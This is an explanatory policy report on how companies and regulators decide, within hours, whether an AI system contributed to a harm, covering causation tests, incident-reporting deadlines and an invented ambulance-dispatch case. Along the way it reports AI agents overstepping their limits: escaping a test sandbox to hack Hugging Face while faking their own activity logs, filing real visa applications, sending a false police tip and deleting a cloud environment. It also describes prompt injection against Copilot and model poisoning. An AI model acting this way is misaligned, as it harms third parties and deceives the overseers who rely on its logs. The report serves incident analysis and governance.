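# Deciding within hours whether an AI system contributed to a harm

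## What has to be decided, and by whom

An AI incident is an event in which someone was harmed, or nearly harmed, and an AI system may have contributed. It can be a car crash with driver-assistance software switched on, or a benefits algorithm cutting a disabled person's hours of care. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit archive that relies on press reports, had indexed more than 1,200 such events by October 2025, 279 of them since the start of that year. After many of these events, somebody has to say within hours or a few days whether AI played any part. A company may have to say so in a form it files with a regulator, or a police chief may have to tell reporters.

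Some definitions of "incident" already specify how an AI system must be connected to a harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The AI Incident Database accepts an alleged harm in which an AI system is "implicated". The OECD, an intergovernmental body with its own incident monitor, requires that the development, use or malfunction of the system "directly or indirectly leads to" the harm. Hoffmann's definition is stricter and requires a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The same death can therefore count as an incident under one definition and not under another, even when everyone agrees on the facts.

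### Three questions that sound like one

People ask "did the AI do it?" as if that were a single question. It bundles three:

- Was an AI system in use anywhere in the chain of events?
- Which system was it, down to the version?
- Did it make a difference to whether, when or how badly the harm occurred?

An AI system was *involved* if it was used during the events that led to the harm, whether or not it changed the outcome. It *contributed* if it made a difference, alone or together with other causes. It was the *sole cause* only if nothing else made a difference, which is almost never true.

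Both sides in the dispute over a December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business accept that AI tools were involved, but they disagree about whether the tools contributed. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a Financial Times account from four people familiar with the matter, who said engineers had set Kiro, an AI coding tool, to make some changes, and it opted to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon called the presence of AI tools a coincidence. In its own statement, it blamed a misconfigured role (a wrongly set access permission) and added that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. That may well be right, but it addresses whether AI tools are special in this respect, not whether Kiro contributed to this outage. If Kiro did delete the environment, then both its action and the permission that allowed it made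 a difference that day.

An AI system's involvement can be harder to see than this. An attacker can plant instructions in material that an agent reads, causing the agent to misuse an ordinary tool. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents involving agents, points out that agents can contribute this way to incidents that nobody classifies as AI incidents, and that such incidents are still hard to separate from AI incidents.

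In March 2018, an Uber test car under automated control killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* records that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The software was driving the car and did not avoid her, so on any ordinary reading it contributed to her death. Yet the board's formal list of causes omits the misclassification, and someone who read only that list could miss the software's part. The probable cause listed is the human operator's failure to watch the road because of a cell phone. The contributing factors listed are Uber's safety management, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and the state's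 weak oversight of testing.

Real cases in which an AI system was the sole cause of a harm are hard to find. Hoffmann describes one that comes close, an algorithm that allotted home-care hours in Arkansas. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and got the calculation wrong for more than 19% of beneficiaries. Despite a stream of complaints, the state agency and the vendor failed to notice the errors until a lawsuit made them inspect the software. Better checks would have spared at least some people the harm, so the algorithm was not the sole cause.

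Asking whether the AI system contributed to the harm is more useful than asking whether it was the sole cause. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) counts an actor as causally responsible if it was a cause, even if it was not the only or most important one. The paper also stresses that blame and liability require more than being a cause. Legal tests of contribution vary, but all of them become harder to apply correctly if an investigator's finding that the AI was not the only cause is made public as a claim that it was not a cause at all.

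Which AI system was involved is often the hardest question to answer from outside. Many AI products consist of one company's software built around another company's model. Outsiders generally cannot tell which model a product uses, as Hoffmann notes, and a provider can change or retire that model without telling anyone. How the system is labeled also affects how people judge its causal role. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that when a scenario split an AI system into an agentic tool and a language model, people judged the agentic tool to be more of a cause than the language model.

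### An invented case: the ambulance call

In this invented case, an ambulance service uses an AI agent to help its dispatchers. When a call comes in, the agent transcribes it, retrieves a protocol (the written guidance for that kind of complaint) and proposes a priority. For one call, it proposes "low", and the dispatcher accepts. The ambulance is slow to arrive, and the caller dies.

The ambulance service is the *deployer*, the body that uses the system in its own work. A software company is the *provider*, the body that supplies the system. It rents the language model inside the agent from a third firm.

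An *agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools towards a goal. A *run* is one execution of the agent, here from the incoming call to the proposed priority. Each *step* in a run is a single model call, tool call, retrieval or memory operation. A *trace* is the stored record of a run. *Telemetry* is all the data a system records automatically about its own operation, including traces, response times and error counts. A good trace records more than the conversation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls for the inputs and outputs of every component, including the code around the model that assembles its prompts and passes its requests to tools.

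Six things could have made the difference:

- Transcription. The agent may have lost or garbled the words that mattered.
- Retrieval. It may have had the right words and fetched the wrong protocol, or an old version of the right one.
- Ranking. With the right words and the right protocol, it may still have set the priority too low.
- The dispatcher, who could have overruled the proposal.
- Traffic, which may have held up the ambulance at any priority.
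- The illness. The caller may have been beyond help from the start.

Several of these can be true together. *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, a proposal for how hospitals should review AI failures, warns against blaming an event entirely on the AI or entirely on the clinician. It instead traces the event from the patient's situation through the input, the output, the screen and the user's reading of it to the action and its consequence (*AI Morbidity and Mortality*, 2026). The dispatcher's click is one step in that sequence, and "low" on the screen helped to shape it. Hoffmann describes automation bias, the tendency to treat machine output as more objective than it is, and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number or label already given. In one case Hoffmann reviews, a testing company used voice recognition to catch people who sat English tests for others. The software flagged 97% of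 recordings, a rate that should have raised alarm, yet human reviewers still marked more than half of those tests invalid. Having a human in the loop is therefore weak evidence that the AI's proposal made no difference. Blaming that human is also convenient, and Porter and colleagues warn that the nearest human operator can end up liable for a system they had little control over.

The ambulance service can confirm within minutes that the AI system was involved, because its proposal was on the dispatcher's screen. The service probably knows the product's name but not which version of the model ran that night. Deciding whether the system contributed to the harm means deciding whether a higher priority would have brought the ambulance sooner and, if so, whether the earlier arrival would have saved the caller. The trace helps establish the agent's steps, but it contains nothing about the roads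 or the caller's illness.

### Who decides, and what they can see

At least five bodies may have to answer some version of the question of whether an AI system contributed to a harm, each with a different part of the evidence.

| Who | What they have to decide | What they can see in the ambulance case |
|---|---|---|
| Provider (the software company) | Whether to report, and whether to change or withdraw the product | Its own code, prompts, change logs and any traces it keeps; not the inside of the model it rents |
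| Deployer (the ambulance service) | Whether to keep using the agent, and whom to tell | The call recording, the dispatcher's actions, vehicle positions, and the traces its contract lets it reach |
| Regulator | Whether to open a case or order changes | The reports it receives, and whatever it has the power to demand |
| Outside investigator | What happened and why | At first, outputs and witness accounts; more if the holders cooperate |
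| Database editor | Whether to list the event, and under which labels | News stories and public statements |

What an investigator can conclude about an incident depends on their access to the system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates this with an invented incident in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider can inspect the training data and links the behaviour to poisoned examples with high confidence. The firm has logs, prompts and retrieved documents. It can show that a suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour and that its own policy checks ran as configured, and it reaches medium confidence. The regulator has the outputs and a stand-in model to experiment on. It can show that the assistant behaved harmfully but not whether the fault lay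 in the model or in what people fed it, and it later learns that the provider has already updated the model. These confidence levels are part of the thought experiment, not measurements, but the underlying problem seems real: the people first hurt by a failure often have the least access to the evidence that best explains it.

Ezell and colleagues met the same problem with a real flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, where a malicious email could make the assistant leak confidential data. From public information, they could not tell whether Copilot had failed to recognise the hidden commands as hostile or had recognised them and complied anyway, and the two failures need different fixes.

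Database editors work furthest from the evidence. On February 28, 2026, a US missile strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed well over a hundred people. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) states that a military AI system, "reportedly Claude", caused a fatal targeting error. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* more cautiously describes a targeting system as "reportedly implicated" and names Palantir's Maven Smart System, which reportedly incorporates Anthropic's model Claude. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Just Security summarises press accounts of a preliminary military inquiry that traced the error to outdated target data. The inquiry was still examining whether an AI-assisted system played a part, which officials thought unlikely.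 A count of AI-caused deaths based on database entries will therefore differ depending on which of the two databases is used.

### Why a fast answer is often a bad one

A decision made within hours rests on little evidence. The day after the Tempe crash, the city's police chief, Sylvia Moir, had seen footage from the car's cameras and had the operator's account that it was "like a flash". Jenkins (2018), in *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault*, reported Moir's view that the collision would have been hard to avoid "in any kind of mode", human or automated. The later federal investigation also drew on the driving system's data and on video of the operator looking down towards a phone. Police first put the car's speed at 38 mph, but the system's record showed it approaching at 45 mph.

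An early answer can also wrongly implicate an AI system. Two days after a Tesla crash killed two men in Spring, Texas, in April 2021, a constable said authorities were certain that nobody had been driving. Fortune's *In fatal Tesla crash, 'no one' was driving, investigators say* (2021) reported that they based this on the position of the bodies. Suspicion turned to Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system. Almost two years later, federal investigators concluded that the driver had probably been at the wheel and had moved to the back seat after the impact. *Deadly Texas Tesla crash mystery solved* (Krisher, 2023) reported that they found Autopilot could not have worked on that street, which had no lane lines, and attributed the crash to speed and alcohol.

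A second difficulty is that the people with the best evidence may be the ones who face the consequences of what it shows. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, stopped, and then dragged her more than 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise had video of this, but its one-day report to the federal regulator left out the dragging. The company handed over the video that same day but did not correct the account in its ten-day report, and it later agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Most cases will be less stark, but Ezell and colleagues point out that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find.

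Information that people first accept as true continues to shape their memory, reasoning and decisions after it is retracted, which psychologists call the continued-influence effect (*Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*). In a typical experiment, participants read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused a warehouse fire, and a later message withdraws that cause. When asked what could have led to the explosions, many still name the liquids. Corrections reduce this reliance, but often not to the level of people who never saw the false cause (*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*). These experiments use fictional stories, and a trained investigator who can reopen a file may do better. The effect is still a reason to word a first answer about cause as provisional.

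*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) separates triage from a verdict. Triage ranks possible causes for investigation, while a verdict names the responsible action and the step where it happened, with enough evidence for another reviewer to challenge it. A few hours are often enough for triage. On the first evening, the ambulance service could truthfully say that an AI agent proposed the priority and that the agent's transcription, retrieval and ranking are all under examination.

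The work then follows a rough order. The service finds out which deadline applies and what event started it, and chooses the standard of contribution it has to meet. It secures the records before they change and identifies the system and its version. Then it estimates whether the caller would have died anyway, looks in the trace for the step that may have failed, and re-runs steps to check. It codes the case in terms a second coder would also choose, files the first report, and corrects it as evidence comes in. If the deadline arrives before this work is finished, it files the report with the gaps marked. How much the service can finish by then depends largely on what it and its supplier arranged to record before the call.

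## Find the deadline and what starts it

Laws written for AI mostly give a company days to make its first report. If someone dies, the European Union's AI Act allows at most ten days. California allows 15 days for most of the incidents its law covers, and 24 hours where people are in imminent danger. It is harder to determine when the count starts than how long it runs. Some rules count from when a company learns of an incident, and others from when it reaches a conclusion about the incident, which can be weeks or months later.

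The EU deadlines below follow the European Commission's *Article 73*, the official online text of the Act's article on serious incidents. Sidhu and colleagues quote California's definitions, and Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, give the deadlines for New York and Illinois. The securities rule comes from a Reuters explainer by Merken and Scarcella (2026), *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*

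| Rule | Who reports | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Causal finding needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73: a death | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Suspicion that the system caused it; otherwise awareness of the incident | Immediately, and within 10 days | Suspicion |
| Article 73: widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The same | Awareness | Immediately, and within 2 days | For a disruption, that the system led to it "directly or indirectly" |
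| Article 73: other serious incidents | The same | Finding a causal link or its reasonable likelihood; otherwise awareness | Immediately, and within 15 days | "Reasonable likelihood" of a link |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | No starting event given | "Without undue delay" | That the event meets the Act's definition of a serious incident |
| California SB 53; New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 from the start of 2027 | Developer of a frontier model | Discovery (California) | 15 days in California, or 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury; 72 hours in the other two | Varies by type of incident; one type needs no harm at all |
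| US federal process, begun October 2026 | AI developers | Nothing fixed in law | "Immediately", as a demand | None fixed |
| US securities rules | Public companies | The company's finding that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors | 4 business days | None; the finding concerns investors |

The EU classes an AI system as high-risk if legislators consider it a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. General-purpose models can do many different tasks, and the EU describes the most advanced as models "with systemic risk". American state laws use the term "frontier models" for roughly the same group.

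The Act counts an event as a serious incident only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A near miss therefore does not qualify.

### Which of these rules apply yet

The Commission said in September 2025 that Article 73 would apply from August 2026. The EU then amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). One postponed duty requires certain deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they switch it on. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives its new date as December 2, 2027.

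It is less clear whether the delay also covers incident reporting. Article 73 is in a separate chapter of the Act, on monitoring products after sale, so a delay to the chapter on high-risk systems does not automatically apply to it. But it would be odd to make providers report incidents in high-risk systems before those systems have to meet the other high-risk requirements. That is a decent argument for the later date, but a provider that relies on it risks a fine for failing to report. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025).

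The reporting duty for general-purpose models already applies. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. The deadline, "without undue delay," gives no number of days. The EU's code of practice for these models has its own reporting provisions, which a provider should read before assuming that the deadline is flexible.

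Guidance on Article 73 is also late. The Act required the Commission to issue it by August 2, 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) came out that September, and the Commission took comments until November 7. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. One example in the draft shows how the Commission was thinking about cause. An AI system gives an incorrect medical analysis, a clinician acts on it, and the patient is harmed. The Commission would treat that as reportable even though a human decision came in between.

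For some companies, the deadline comes from a law other than Article 73. If the provider of a listed high-risk system already has an equivalent reporting duty under other EU law, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Latham & Watkins give the example of critical infrastructure, where the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, has its own reporting rules. Similarly, if an AI system is itself a medical device and a patient dies, the provider reports the death under the device rules and by the deadline they set.

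### Where the pressure of hours comes from

Article 73, the EU rule, requires providers to report every kind of serious incident "immediately". The ten and 15 days it allows are outer limits, so a company often doesn't have a week to work out what happened. After a death, the report is due as soon as the provider suspects that its system was a cause. A provider that suspects this on the first evening but files on the ninth day has broken the rule, even though it met the ten-day limit.

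A few rules set deadlines of one or two days, including California's 24-hour limit. The federal crash report that Cruise filed in 2023, which left out the dragging, was due within a day. Article 73's two-day limit covers failures such as a lasting disruption of a power or water system, where the operator's engineers may still be trying to restore service when the report is due.

Washington's demand for immediate disclosure has little law behind it. It follows a run of incidents in which AI agents under test acted outside their limits. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model meant to practise on a copy of a government form had instead filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the real State Department site. The White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report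 Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of building a reporting system. They discussed no new laws or rules at their first formal meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), and the task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its 120 days run to mid-February 2027, so a developer deciding this winter whether to call Washington is under political pressure to report immediately but has no legal deadline.

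Much of the pressure to decide quickly comes from outside the law. A reporter can set the deadline. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. For an organisation that uses an AI system every day, the shortest deadline is for deciding whether to keep using it. The ambulance service will take another emergency call within minutes of the fatal one, and somebody has to decide whether the agent should handle it. That person needs some view of whether the agent is dangerous, long before anyone could defend the view to a regulator.

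People outside the company may also need the information to protect themselves. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, and OpenAI waited a month before telling the government, then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation.

### Counting from awareness and counting from a finding

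OpenAI's month in Australia shows what happens when a company counts the deadline from its own conclusion. Some rules do count it that way. American securities law gives a public company four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident, starting when the company determines that the incident is material, meaning important to investors.

Suppose two companies have identical incidents on March 1 and learn of them that day. Company A investigates hard and establishes the cause on March 4. Company B assigns one person part-time and establishes the cause on April 10. Under a rule that allows 15 days from awareness, both must report by March 16. Under a rule that allows four days from a causal finding, A must report by March 8 and B by April 14. B gets more than five extra weeks by being slow, and if it never reaches a finding, it never has to report. The second kind of rule therefore needs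 a separate limit on how long the finding can take.

The case for waiting is that reports filed on the first suspicion will include many in which the AI turns out to have done nothing. Early suspicion can fall on the wrong cause, as it fell on Autopilot after the crash in Spring, Texas, and a regulator that receives hundreds of these reports may miss the few that matter. Article 73 is meant to combine the benefits of reporting early and of waiting. It sets a low causal threshold, adds an outer limit that runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident, and lets the company file an incomplete report first and a full one later. This seems to me the best design in the table, because a slow investigation can't extend the limit and the company doesn't have to pretend to know more than it does.

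The outer limit runs from the day the company becomes aware of "the serious incident", which the Act defines as one that an AI system led to. A provider that knew about the death from the start could therefore argue that the ten days began only weeks later, when it learned that its system had led to the death. The better reading is that knowing about the death and the system's involvement is enough to start the ten days. Otherwise the outer limit would start no earlier than the causal finding, and would not limit how long a provider could take to reach that finding.

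Counting from awareness creates its own bad incentive to avoid finding out. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. Anthropic would probably have met a limit of 15 days from awareness, but the police had held the false tip for more than two months, and they criticised the delay. A reporting deadline fixes this only if the company also has to monitor what its systems do.

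Companies also delay because plaintiffs and prosecutors can use a candid report against them, as Hoefer notes. Under the Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. In mid-November 2026 the Super Intelligence Force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report voluntarily, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Because this is only advice to agencies and departs sharply from October's warnings, a company's lawyers may not give it much weight.

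### Rules that avoid the causal question

A rule can also base reporting on a fact that can be checked in a log, instead of on what caused the harm. For instance, a crash-reporting rule could require a report whenever automated driving was on shortly before the impact. Under that rule, the Tempe crash would have been reportable at once, before anyone settled how much the operator's phone mattered. The company and the regulator would rarely disagree about whether a report was due, and the company would gain nothing by investigating slowly.

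The drawback is that the reports then measure involvement, so their total is not a count of crashes caused by automation. They include a self-driving car that another driver hits from behind at a red light, even though its software played no part in the crash. They also miss some crashes in which the software may have been decisive, such as when it hands control back to a startled driver just before the chosen window.

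The stand-in also works badly for systems that are always on. The Arkansas agency used its home-care algorithm in every allocation, so a rule based on whether the algorithm was running would have made every cut in hours reportable, including the correct ones.

Federal agencies have tried a substitute test based on behaviour. In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator set up. Nobody outside the developer has to be affected. The visa applications look like a fair example of a control incident, as Hoefer says, and a developer could classify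 them as one without showing that they harmed anyone.

Even here, the developer still has to investigate causes. The definition excludes cases where an adversary's instructions were the primary cause of the agent's actions, so the developer has to establish whether the agent acted on its own or followed text that an attacker had planted. This may take as long as finding the cause of a harm. An agent that faithfully follows its instructions but gives a dangerously wrong answer has not caused a control incident.

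### Why California and the EU treated the same hack differently

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. California says OpenAI did not have to report the hack to the state. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office later said the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

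Neither statement identifies which part of the definition the hack failed to meet. SB 53 covers four types of incident. Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. A third type requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and it would be hard to argue that a break-in at one company qualifies.

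That leaves deception. A developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques against it to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Investigators from the research nonprofit METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which seems a lot like deceiving the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the wording that Sidhu and colleagues quote is narrower. OpenAI's test measured how well its models could hack, so it was arguably not designed to elicit lying to OpenAI. If it wasn't, the exclusion doesn't apply, and the duty to report depends on whether the faked logs showed a materially increased catastrophic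 risk.

California may still have been right. Fischer and Presta judge that no breakout so far has clearly met the state's threshold. But METR didn't publish its findings until late August, so the officials who spoke at the August 10 hearing may not have known about the logs. The developer applies the threshold first, using evidence that only it holds, so the state may never see the facts that would change the answer.

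OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but that doesn't settle whether the law required it to, and lawyers disagree. Fischer and Presta think the hack arguably falls outside the Act's definition because it caused none of the listed harms. The Commission includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but in guidance that isn't binding. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

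Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an inquiry into both OpenAI and Anthropic and reports doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since.

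GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends making near misses reportable, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Under either regime, this change would have made the Hugging Face hack reportable without any argument over whether it involved injury or catastrophe. It would also produce many more reports, and regulators would need the staff to read them.

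### The deadline in the ambulance case

This example assumes that the fatal call comes in on a Friday night in the EU in spring 2029, when all the postponed duties apply, and that the Act classes the dispatch agent as high-risk. The supplier should have settled that classification before selling the product. If the agent also counts as a medical device, the death is reported to the device regulator under different rules.

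Article 73 puts the duty to report on the software company, but by midnight only the ambulance service knows that the caller has died. The ten-day limit runs from the date on which the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, and the meaning of "where applicable" is open to argument. The software company should plan for the stricter reading, in which the ambulance service's knowledge started the ten days on Friday night. If the service first mentions the death in a routine call the following Thursday, six of those days will have passed.

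The software company should plan to report well before the ten days are up. The service's night manager can see a "low" priority on the screen, a late ambulance and a death. Once the company has the same facts, it should assume that it suspects a causal relationship and send an incomplete report straight away. Traffic or the illness may turn out to explain everything, but the company can doubt that the software contributed and still suspect that it did. The dispatcher's acceptance of the proposal is no reason to wait, given the Commission's example of the clinician who acts on a faulty analysis.

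The firm that supplies the underlying language model may have its own duty under Article 55 if its model is advanced enough. It will probably hear about the death only if the software company tells it.

The AI-specific duties would not apply to the same call in California. SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which leaves out the ambulance service and almost certainly the software company. The model's developer may be covered, but a wrongly ranked emergency call involves no stolen weights, no deception of the developer and no loss of control in any ordinary sense. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition. The federal practices don't apply either, because they concern training and evaluation, and this agent was in use and doing what its operator had asked. Other laws on health care or public services may still require a report, but without a question specifically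 about AI.

Wherever the call happens, the night manager should write down when staff learned of the death, when anyone first suspected the agent, and when the service told its supplier. These times are easy to record on Friday night, but people may remember them differently by the time a regulator asks.

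## Choose the standard of contribution

People who agree on every fact of the ambulance call can still disagree about whether the agent contributed to the death if they apply different tests. A prosecutor might have to prove that the caller would have lived without the agent's mistake. The maker of a medical device sold in the United States has to report a death if the device "may have caused or contributed to" it. The ambulance service and its supplier should choose a test before they read the trace, because afterwards they will be tempted to choose whichever one gives the more comfortable answer.

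The tests differ in the causal connection they require and in how certain it must be. Some require a factor to have decided the outcome, others only that it added to it. The required certainty ranges from proof beyond reasonable doubt to suspicion. Courts mostly argue about the connection, while reporting rules mostly lower the certainty required, so the order below, from strict to loose, is approximate.

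### The tests that courts use

Under the strictest standard, the but-for test, something contributed to a harm only if the harm would not have occurred without it. In *Burrage v. United States*, Justice Scalia (2014) applied this test to the death of Joshua Banka, who had taken several drugs, including heroin that Marcus Burrage sold him. Federal law set a 20-year minimum sentence if death "results from" the drug. Two experts testified that the heroin contributed, but neither could say that Banka would have lived without it. One said only that death would have been "very less likely". The Supreme Court held that this testimony was not enough and reversed the conviction on that count.

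A but-for cause need not be the only cause or the main one. Scalia gives the example of a man weakened by several diseases who is then poisoned. The poison is a but-for cause of his death if he would have lived without it. An AI system that misreads a scan is a but-for cause of a death if a correct reading would have led to treatment that saved the patient.

The but-for test oddly clears both causes when each would have been enough on its own. If one attacker fatally stabs a man at the moment another fatally shoots him, each can say that the victim would have died anyway. Courts generally hold both liable. The same would apply to two AI systems that independently send a fatal shutdown command to the same ventilator at the same moment. Scalia calls such cases rare. The Court did not have to rule on them because no expert thought the heroin alone would have killed Banka.

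AI harms may more often involve many small causes, none of them sufficient alone or necessary. *Prosser and Keeton*, a leading American treatise on tort law, proposed counting each actor as a cause if the harm would not have happened without their combined conduct and the ordinary but-for test, applied to each actor separately, would excuse them all. As of 1984, the treatise could cite no court that had adopted the proposal.

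The substantial-factor test asks whether something was an important part of what produced the harm. A navigation app that sends a truck onto a closed bridge is a substantial factor in the crash that follows, while an app that delayed the truck by a minute an hour earlier is not. The test is often not much looser than but-for. Apart from cases with two sufficient causes, the same treatise found no case in which an act could be called a substantial factor even though the event would have happened without it. California's standard jury instruction usually includes a sentence to the same effect. Other courts have read the test more loosely, and Scalia objected that nobody could say how substantial a factor had to be, such as whether it would be enough to make a death 50 percent more likely, or 15, or five.

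Material contribution is a looser standard than but-for causation. In *Bonnington Castings v. Wardlaw* (1956), Wardlaw, a steel worker, had developed lung disease from silica dust. Some of the dust came from grinders whose extraction system his employer had failed to keep clear, and some came from a hammer for which no extraction system existed. The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, held the employer liable because the dust from the grinders had made more than a negligible contribution to the disease. Wardlaw did not have to show that he would have stayed healthy without that dust.

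This test suits harms that build up, such as a nurse's breakdown after a scheduling system repeatedly assigns them unsafe shifts. It can also apply to delay. In *Williams v. Bermuda Hospitals Board* (2016), a hospital was slow to treat a man's appendicitis, and infection built up while he waited. The Privy Council in London held that the delay had materially contributed to the damage to his heart and lungs.

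Some courts instead treat the loss of a chance as the injury. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court in Massachusetts let a family recover for a doctor's failure to diagnose stomach cancer, although the patient's chance of survival had been below half from the start. The court scaled the damages to the chance he lost. The House of Lords had rejected this approach in *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), where a late diagnosis cut a man's chance of being free of cancer for ten years from 42% to 25%. If an AI tool missed a tumour and halved a patient's already poor odds, the harm could therefore lead to damages in Massachusetts but not in England.

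### The tests in reporting rules

The AI Act's phrase "directly or indirectly leads to" requires a connection to the harm, but "indirectly" allows that connection to run through another person or machine, such as the clinician in the Commission's example.

The Act requires only a "reasonable likelihood" of a link, or suspicion after a death, and sets no numerical threshold for either. Under the EU's rules for medical devices, a link need only be "reasonably possible", which sounds like a lower standard, though it would be hard to show that it works differently in practice. If a factory robot injures a worker and the log shows an unexplained command from the AI controller a second earlier, the provider has probably established a reasonable likelihood of a link, even if it doesn't yet know what the command did.

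The loosest wording is "may have caused or contributed to", from the US Food and Drug Administration's rule on reporting device incidents. The rule covers a death if the device was, or may have been, a factor in it, including through user error. The maker of an insulin pump with an AI dosing adviser would have to report a death after a wrong dose even if the patient had typed in the wrong number.

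To see how much these tests differ, suppose that a year after the ambulance call, the experts agree that the agent should have ranked the call high and that its "low" ranking delayed the ambulance. They also agree that a prompt ambulance would have given the caller a real chance of surviving, but that the caller would more likely than not have died anyway.

| Test | Does the agent's mistake meet it? |
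|---|---|
| But-for cause | No. The caller would probably have died anyway |
| Several sufficient causes | No. The delay would not have killed a healthy person |
| Substantial factor | No in California; possibly in courts that read the test loosely |
| Material contribution | Arguable, if the illness grew worse during the delay and that led to the death |
| Loss of chance | Yes, where the law compensates for a lost chance of survival and extends this to emergency dispatch |
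| "Directly or indirectly leads to" | Arguable. The route through the dispatcher is no obstacle, but the death may not have depended on the delay |
| "Reasonable likelihood" of a link | Probably, unless a court takes "likelihood" to mean more likely than not |
| "May have caused or contributed to" | Yes |

### Reportable and still not liable

On these facts, the software company has to report the death, even though it would probably defeat an ordinary negligence claim over it. Suspicion is enough to require a report because a report only starts an inquiry, which the regulator can close if nothing comes of it, whereas liability requires proof because a judgment takes away someone's money or liberty.

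In *Burrage*, testimony that heroin was a contributing factor could not support the 20-year minimum, though it would easily have met a rule about drugs that "may have contributed" to a death. Scalia pointed out that Congress could have written "contributes to" but chose other words.

A company that declines to report because "our system was not the cause" is applying the test a court would use, not the test for reporting. Reporters and politicians make the opposite mistake when they treat a filed report as a finding that the system caused the harm. Deciding that an event is not reportable also doesn't protect anyone from a lawsuit. For example, a broken wrist may not be serious enough to report under Article 73, but the injured person can still sue.

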